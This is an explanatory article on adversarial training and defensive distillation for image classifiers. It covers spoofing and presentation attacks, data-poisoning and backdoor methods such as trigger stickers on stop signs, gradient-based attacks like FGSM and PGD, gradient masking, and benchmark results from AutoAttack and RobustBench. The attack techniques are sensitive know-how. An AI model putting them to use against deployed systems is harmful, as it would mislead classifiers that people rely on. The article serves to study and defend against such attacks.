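# Adversarial training and defensive distillation as defences against spoofed inputs and poisoned training data

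## What are spoofing and data poisoning, and how do they fool a classifier?

Adversarial training and defensive distillation are two ways of training a machine-learning model to make it harder for an attacker to fool. Both come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Security advice often recommends them against spoofing, in which someone presents a deceptive input to a working system, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data the system learns from. Researchers devised both methods for the narrower problem of small, calculated changes to an input.

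### Classifiers and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes: a photograph to "stop sign" or "speed limit", an email to "spam" or "legitimate". Most of the classifiers in this field are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. An image enters the network as a list of pixel brightnesses. The network turns the list into one raw score per class (the logits), and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of class i, the probability of that class is

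p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classification, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so it is close to 0 for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of the rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled examples.

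The same calculation works on the input. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the pixels shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the network more wrong. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot describe an attack on a picture of an aeroplane. The attacker finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, then changes the picture slightly in that direction.

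Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that starts with the simplest case, a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the total grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For a 28-by-28 image (784 pixels), with ε and m both at 0.1, the score rises by 7.84, which in a two-class model multiplies the odds by more than two thousand. In one experiment, a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after shifts of 0.25 per pixel, on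 a scale where black to white is 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness. Another explanation is that networks rely on image features that people do not perceive as meaningful. Under either explanation, the direction of the change matters far more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared calculated changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Accuracy was still 51% under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but calculated changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

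### Two meanings of spoofing

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by when they happen. It calls an attack on a trained model in use evasion, and the attacker can only choose what inputs to give the model. NIST traces evasion back to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. A poisoning attack happens during training, when the attacker can change the model itself. The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

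Spoofing belongs to the time of use, but the word covers two rather different things.

In one sense of spoofing, the attacker computes a small change to a real input that makes a model misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. If the input is a picture, a person would still classify the altered version correctly.

In the other sense, the attacker presents a fake, such as a mask, a recording of the account holder's voice, or a false signal aimed at a sensor. The attacker can make the fake without calculating anything about the classifier. Specialists in biometrics call this a presentation attack. ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard that sets out the vocabulary for detecting such attacks, covers only what happens at the capture device, such as a camera or fingerprint reader. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*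 (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes between giving the sensors something false to pick up and altering the images after the sensors have collected them.

The difference matters because an adversarial example must lie close to a genuine input whose class is known, and a mask has no such original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, make the same point about hidden voice commands, sounds that a phone treats as speech and a person does not. These are not strictly adversarial examples, because they do not resemble an original input. The fault may not even lie in the classification. A face matcher that identifies a good photograph of the account holder as the account holder is, in a sense, right, but the system lacked a check that a live person was in front of the camera.

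The line between a physical disguise and a calculated alteration is not sharp. For example, researchers have printed eyeglass frames with a computed pattern that misleads face recognition, and these frames are both. NIST classes masks and deepfakes as evasion, along with pixel-level attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found it unclear why small perturbations should pose a different security problem from attacker-made inputs that bear no relation to a clean one. They also criticised papers on defences for mostly studying toy games.

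That seems a fair complaint about what researchers choose to study. But it is hard to judge a defence without the distinction, because a method that trains a network on small alterations gives it no examples of anything else. Security Boulevard's *Types of Adversarial ML Attacks and How To Overcome Them* (2023) mixes the two senses. It recommends defensive distillation for spotting spoofed fingerprints, but the method's inventors had tested it against computed changes to handwritten digits and small photographs.

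### Three kinds of poisoning

Poisoning is possible because few organisations make all their own training data. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual ways a company is exposed: it collects examples from the internet or an outside vendor, fine-tunes a ready-made network (trains it briefly on new data), or pays someone else to do the training. The attacker inserts examples or modifies existing ones, and sometimes controls the labels too. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels, and the poisoned examples carry labels that look correct to anyone who checks.

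Attackers use availability poisoning to lower a model's overall accuracy. NIST's example is a 2008 attack on spam filters. The attacker sends spam padded with many words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail, until it is no longer worth using.

Targeted poisoning aims to make a classifier get particular inputs wrong without affecting the rest. Cinà and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a classifier of dogs and parrots to label one specific dog photograph "parrot". The attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a parrot so that the network's internal representation of it matches that of the dog photograph. The altered picture is still correctly labelled "parrot". After fine-tuning on it, the network misclassifies the dog photograph but still classifies nearly everything else correctly.

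A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Gu and colleagues put yellow stickers on some of the stop signs in a training set and relabelled those pictures as speed limits. The classifier trained on this set classified clean stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with a sticker as speed limits.

A backdoor attack requires the attacker to act twice, first to plant a trigger in the training data and later to present it to the trained classifier. According to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data. A picture with a trigger can look much like an adversarial example, but it exploits a weakness that the attacker created rather than one that ordinary training produced.

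Some kinds of poisoning are also harder for the model's owner to notice than others. NIST points out that routine accuracy checks usually reveal availability poisoning. A model with targeted or backdoor poisoning can pass those checks because it still works on clean data.

Papers use different names for the types of poisoning attack. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives "untargeted" and "indiscriminate" as synonyms for availability attacks, and groups targeted and backdoor attacks together as attacks on integrity. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning. The disagreement over the word "availability" matters more. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses it only for attacks that slightly perturb the whole training set, and uses "indiscriminate" for attacks that add new samples or change existing ones without limit. A faint change to every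 image and a batch of wrong labels may have the same aim, but there is no reason to expect one defence to work equally well against both.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a defence works means little without a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this description a threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

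An attacker may want the classifier to give any wrong answer, or may need a particular one. In malware detection, the error that matters is classifying a malicious program as benign, and a defender may not care much about the reverse.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, but should not rely on keeping the method secret.

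Capabilities are what the attacker may change. For poisoning this might be a share of the training examples, with or without their labels. For adversarial examples it is usually a perturbation budget, again written ε, which caps the distance between the original input and the altered one. Carlini and Wagner describe the three common ways of measuring that distance:

- L0 counts how many pixels changed, however much each one changed.
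- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels changed.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker may make. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the faint change to every pixel but not the large change to one, and an L0 budget of one pixel does the opposite.

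None of these norms matches human perception exactly, and real attackers don't have to observe them. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited". They argue for using it because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Withstanding those small changes does not show that a model would also withstand realistic attacks.

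Given a threat model, a classifier can be measured in two ways. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Figures from different threat models also cannot be compared directly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example that the success rates of a backdoor that produces a chosen error and a patch that merely degrades performance measure different risks.

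### Transfer and adaptive attacks

Keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited protection, because an adversarial example computed to fool one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this transfer by splitting 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and training networks on each. They computed minimal alterations that fooled one network every time. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits. A network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9%, not far above the 2.4% that random noise of similar size produced. But when the researchers enlarged the alterations by about two-thirds, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while equally strong noise left both below 3%.

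An attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute for it. In the procedure Goodfellow and Papernot describe, the attacker submits chosen inputs to the defended model, records its outputs, and trains the substitute to imitate them. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute and tries them on the original.

This also explains how a defence can appear to work without protecting the classifier. If a classifier reports only a label, such as "aeroplane", and no probability, a tiny change to the picture leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows gradients has no direction to follow. But every picture that fooled the classifier when it reported probabilities still fools it, and an attacker can find many of them by using a substitute model. Hiding the gradient in this way, which Goodfellow and Papernot call gradient masking,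 makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any.

For that reason, Carlini and colleagues put little weight on tests with off-the-shelf attacks, which other researchers tuned against other defences. They give more weight to adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows the specific defence and investigates why existing attacks fail on it. If the gradient is useless, the attacker might switch to a different loss function or a substitute model. An adaptive attack can refute a defence but can't prove that it works, because an attack nobody has found yet might still succeed.

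### Where the two defences came from

Adversarial training goes back to the 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of these examples into the training set of a small digit classifier, and its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard technique for limiting its weights. These figures don't measure resistance to attack. Computing the examples was too slow for wide use. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical by finding a much faster way to produce them.

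A year later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was already used to compress a large network into a small one, by training the small one on the large one's output probabilities. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same shape and used distillation to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. They state that they do not consider attacks at training time.

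So both methods began as answers to perturbed inputs, and any use against poisoning came afterwards. Two defences and two threats make four cases, and a result in one is weak evidence about the others:

- Adversarial training against spoofed inputs. Small computed perturbations are what the method was made for. Masks, recordings and false signals are a separate matter.
- Defensive distillation against spoofed inputs. The purpose is the same, but the network never trains on an adversarial example, so any protection has to come from the smoother outputs.
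- Adversarial training against poisoned data. The method takes each training label as correct and teaches the network to keep that label when the input changes slightly. Nothing in the procedure checks whether an attacker supplied the label or the picture.
- Defensive distillation against poisoned data. The second network learns from the first one's outputs. If the first learned from poisoned data, its errors may pass to the second or may fade on the way, and only experiments can settle which.

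## How does adversarial training work?

In adversarial training, the trainer alters each picture slightly to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered picture with the original correct label. The network's weights change with every update, so the trainer has to compute new alterations throughout training.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as one formula:

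min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. S is the set of perturbations the threat model allows, such as every change of at most ε per pixel, and E is the average over the data.

The inner maximum in the formula is an attack that searches the allowed perturbations for the one that gives the highest loss, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make the average loss on those worst cases as low as possible. If S allows no change to the input, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

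If a network's loss is low at the worst allowed perturbation, it is low at all the others too, so no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But this holds only if the inner search finds the true maximum. Training a deep network relies on an approximation of that maximum, and most of the failures described below happen because the approximation is poor.

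### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the inner search can be solved exactly. Suppose a classifier labels inputs +1 or −1 by the sign of a score, w·x + b. It has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an input of class +1 scores 0.5. The attacker may change each feature by 0.1.

As with the 784-pixel image earlier, the attacker shifts each feature according to the sign of its weight, this time to lower the score. Each change lowers it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and a thousand of them lower it by 1. The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so the predicted class changes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03.

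The same reasoning gives a general formula. Define the margin as y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y × Σ w_i δ_i. Since no δ_i can be larger than ε, feature i can lower the margin by at most ε|w_i|, and it does so when δ_i = −ε × y × sign(w_i). The attacker can set each feature independently, so the worst cases add up:

worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

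The term ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. In the example it is 10, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the drop of 1.

Logistic regression, the standard two-class linear model, has the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)). The loss rises as the margin falls, so the perturbation with the worst margin also has the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues could therefore write out adversarial training for this model without any search. It minimises the average of

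log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

In the example, the attack raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97.

The formula also shows that adversarial training pushes a linear model towards features whose signal is larger than the budget. The score of 0.5 could come from 1,000 features that each lean 0.05 towards the right class, with weights of 0.01, or from 20 features that each lean 0.25, with weights of 0.1. The two classifiers do equally well on clean data. But the L1 norm of the second is only 2, so the attack lowers its margin by 0.2 and it still classifies the input correctly.

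Ordinary L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, looks similar but is harsher because its penalty stays the same however confident the classifier becomes, whereas the adversarial penalty fades once the margin is large. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for a network that classified handwritten digits, but L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the error on the training data above 5%.

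### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no such formula. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, treats the network as if it were linear around the input, with the gradient in place of the weights:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
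3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
4. Add ε to each pixel with a plus and subtract ε from each pixel with a minus, then clip any value outside the valid brightness range.

In symbols, the altered picture is x + ε × sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient from step 2. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. FGSM uses the whole budget in a single move.

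Training on these examples cut the digit network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise with the same budget instead, the error rate was still 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise. This fits the linear example, in which random changes hardly moved the score.

Real networks are less linear than FGSM assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist, and it means that one large step can miss the most damaging perturbation by a wide margin.

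### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
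5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and train on the result.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe ten steps as common practice for CIFAR-10, and they use steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of the same size. Ten steps can move a pixel by 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of its allowed range, so the search can reach either limit from any starting point.

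To test whether PGD comes close to the real maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, and none had a much higher loss than the rest. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They accept that isolated points with far higher loss may exist, and the conjecture does not cover attacks that use other kinds of information.

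After the inner search, the trainer treats the perturbed picture as an ordinary training example and uses the gradient of its loss to update the weights. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, but Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient calculation can ignore this shift if the loss is smooth and the search has found the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, yet in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

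Researchers differ on how many pictures to perturb. Mądry and colleagues perturbed all of them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, perturbed 16 in every batch of 32 and gave those less weight in the loss. They also drew ε at random for each picture, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

### TRADES: a dial between clean and robust accuracy

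The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They began by splitting the errors a classifier makes under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a small perturbation can change its answer.

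Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε, with the correct label alternating from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can change every prediction. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time. No attack can change its answer, so its error rate under attack is also 50%, compared with 100% for the accurate classifier.

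Their method, TRADES, has one term in its loss for each kind of error. In the practical form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, the loss for a single example is

L(x, y) + β × KL(p(x_adv) ‖ p(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, p(x) and p(x_adv) are the network's probabilities for the clean and perturbed pictures, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are (it is 0 when they are identical). A few PGD steps find a perturbation that makes this divergence large. The second term does not use the correct label, so it only trains the network to give both pictures the same probabilities.

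The number β sets how much the divergence between the network's two answers adds to the loss. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 on the perturbed one, with the rest going to a single other class. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.31. With β = 1 the total is 0.42. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 1.66, nearly all of it from the divergence. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, while a very large β pushes the network towards the stable but useless constant classifier of the toy case.

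### What it costs

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and all the steps happen before each weight update. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration of ten-step training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 model also trained on 300 million synthetic images and needed more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

Adversarial training also usually requires a larger network, because separating whole boxes of allowed perturbations takes a more complicated decision boundary than separating single points. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every picture to the same class, even though ordinary training on the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

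One-step training is faster than multi-step training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report that one-step training with FGSM took about 2,000 seconds, while multi-step training with PGD took about 7,000 on the same network and data. But one-step training can fail in ways that are easy to miss.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained and tested the network with FGSM, changing each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. The network classified 76.6% of clean pictures and 88.7% of attacked ones correctly, so the attack was clearly not working.

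Adversarial training with FGSM can cause label leaking, in which the network learns to read the correct label from the perturbation instead of classifying the picture. This is possible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. In the two-class linear model, for example, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every input of class +1 and the opposite pattern to every input of class −1.

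As a remedy, Kurakin and colleagues built the perturbation without the correct label, by moving the picture towards the class that the network rated least likely. Accuracy on attacked pictures then fell to 73.4%, back below the 77.3% on clean pictures. But use of the correct label may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even when the trainers made the examples without true labels. The paper suggests that after one-step training, moving along the gradient of the clean picture can lower the loss rather than raise it.

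Removing the leak did not make the network robust either. With the least-likely-class method and the same budget, one-step training raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Under the many-step version of that attack, the trained network's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

### Gradient masking and ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the gap in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples in two ways, and the training objective rewards both equally. The network can become robust, so that no nearby point has a high loss, or its loss surface can become sharply curved close to each training image, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction and the one-step attack produces weak examples.

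The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, because the gradient poorly indicates where the loss is high. The gradient vanishes for a classifier that reports only labels, but in the adversarially trained network it was larger on average than in an ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10).

Tramèr and colleagues showed this on the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, with a budget of 16/256. The one-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%. When they used half the budget on a step in a random direction, to get away from the curved region, and then followed the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

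Attacks computed on another network were also evidence of the masking. One-step examples from an undefended network caused an error rate of 36.3% on the defended network, while those computed on the defended network itself caused 26.6%. An attacker who has the defended network's weights should normally do at least as well as one who doesn't, so masking is a likely reason for the difference.

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its training examples from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. In tests, the worst error rate from transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. A larger network trained this way ranked first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which attackers did not have access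 to the defended models.

The method does little against an attacker who has the model's weights. Many-step attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors as before. It is therefore better understood as a defence against transferred examples than as a replacement for PGD training that needs less computation.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also collapse partway through. The network becomes steadily more robust until its accuracy under many-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs and under the one-step attack used in training stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

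Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measured it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. The random-start method in the table adds noise within the budget before the FGSM step. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget.

| Budget | FGSM, clean accuracy | FGSM, robust accuracy | Random start, robust accuracy | N-FGSM, robust accuracy |
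|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% |
| 4/255 | 87.9% | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.9% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% |
| 12/255 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% |

At 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training does at least as well as the two noisy versions. At 8/255, the usual budget, the plain FGSM network still classifies about 85% of clean pictures correctly but has no robustness. Checking only clean accuracy, or testing only with FGSM, would not reveal the failure. It also happens on the larger pictures in ImageNet, where robust accuracy after FGSM training was 25.9% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255.

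A random start delays the collapse, but it is unclear up to what budget. In another set of results in the same paper, the random-start method had already fallen to zero at 8/255.

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. FGSM changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full ε, however small its gradient. If the gradient were concentrated in only about 30 of them, the FGSM step would point some 84 degrees away from it. In their experiments, the gradient became sharply more concentrated just as robustness collapsed. That timing alone would be weak evidence for a cause, but they also built a version of FGSM that makes the step less uniform when the gradient is concentrated. It did not collapse in any of their tests, which makes the explanation more plausible.

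Other remedies start the step from a perturbation saved earlier in training, or penalise the network when its gradient or its output changes too much between neighbouring points. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions. The best one-step methods came within half a percentage point of the best PGD training in roughly 40% of the training time. One method that penalises changes in the gradient's direction took about 5,600 seconds, which eliminates most of the time saving.

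Plain FGSM kept 37% robust accuracy at 8/255 in that comparison instead of falling to zero. But Pan and Yao saved copies of each network during training and tested the copy that had best withstood a ten-step attack on held-out pictures, so a collapse late in training doesn't show up in the final score. Selecting a copy this way is a sensible precaution for anyone using a one-step method, but it doesn't remove the instability. One of the fast methods averaged 32% robust accuracy over three runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

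## How much protection against perturbed inputs does adversarial training give?

On CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained networks classify about three-quarters of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network under the same attack gets none right. But an attacker with the defended network's weights can still turn a right answer into a wrong one on about one image in five. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images.

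### How AutoAttack works

Most researchers now measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together from four attacks with fixed settings. Nobody has to tune it for a new defence, which removes a common way of overestimating robustness. The four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then resumes from the best point so far.
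- Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits in place of the usual loss. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so a useless gradient does not hinder it.

The ratio of logits deals with a weakness of the usual loss. If someone multiplies all of a network's logits by 100, its answers stay the same, but its probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. This is another form of gradient masking. In its simplest form, the replacement is

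−(z_y − z_other) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the first class is correct, the result is −0.5 both for logits of 2, 1 and 0 and for logits of 200, 100 and 0. One network that Croce and Hein tested had 79.7% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss, but 41.2% with the ratio.

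AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with it, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the model's developers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points, and one fell from 31.4% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%. The most robust models in the comparison all used a variant of adversarial training.

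### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by the lowest robust accuracy known for each. For most networks this is the AutoAttack score, but RobustBench also uses results from stronger or adaptive attacks when other researchers supply them. It accepts only the kinds of network that AutoAttack can test reliably. The table uses RobustBench figures to show some of the increases in the CIFAR-10 score at 8/255.

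| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic pictures, no extra photographs | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
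| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the improvement came from more training data. A network with the same design as the 2020 network in the table, but trained without the extra photographs, has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost nine points lower. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers used image generators to make more.

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A month later, Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that RobustBench had no models newer than 2024. A modified version of the same network, called MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in its internal signals. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack that works around the modification lowered its score to 73.10%.

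Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported a higher figure outside the leaderboard, 74.97% robust accuracy with 95.76% clean accuracy. They used a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and compares every patch with all the others. Most previous record networks were WideResNets, which slide small filters across the picture. Transformers had previously done worse on small datasets. Wu and colleagues attributed this to too little data, so they added 50 million synthetic pictures. They also tested whether the improvement came from a change of optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, but the change only raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.42%.

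On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, Bunzel gives 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy for the top model. The robust figure is probably a little high, because it is a raw AutoAttack score for another MeanSparse network, and stronger attacks lowered MeanSparse scores by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100. It also can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 figure, because the ImageNet budget is smaller.

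### Would more data and computing power solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated why robust accuracy on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 was still so far below 100%. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generator set-ups of different quality, measured by how closely the statistics of their pictures matched those of real CIFAR-10 pictures. Each network saw almost every picture only once. They completed more than 230 training runs.

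They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount and quality of data. For synthetic pictures that match the real ones perfectly, one of these formulas reduces to

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but very slowly. Halving both takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many pictures, which multiplies the computation by more than 350.

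The last term, 0.48, is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy closely followed 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, so the predicted plateau is about 90%. An alternative formula that they fitted has a last term of 0.52, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87%. With synthetic pictures of the quality available in 2024, the remaining loss is about 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%.

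According to the formulas, the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Using more computation to increase both network size and training data produced the record of 73.71%.

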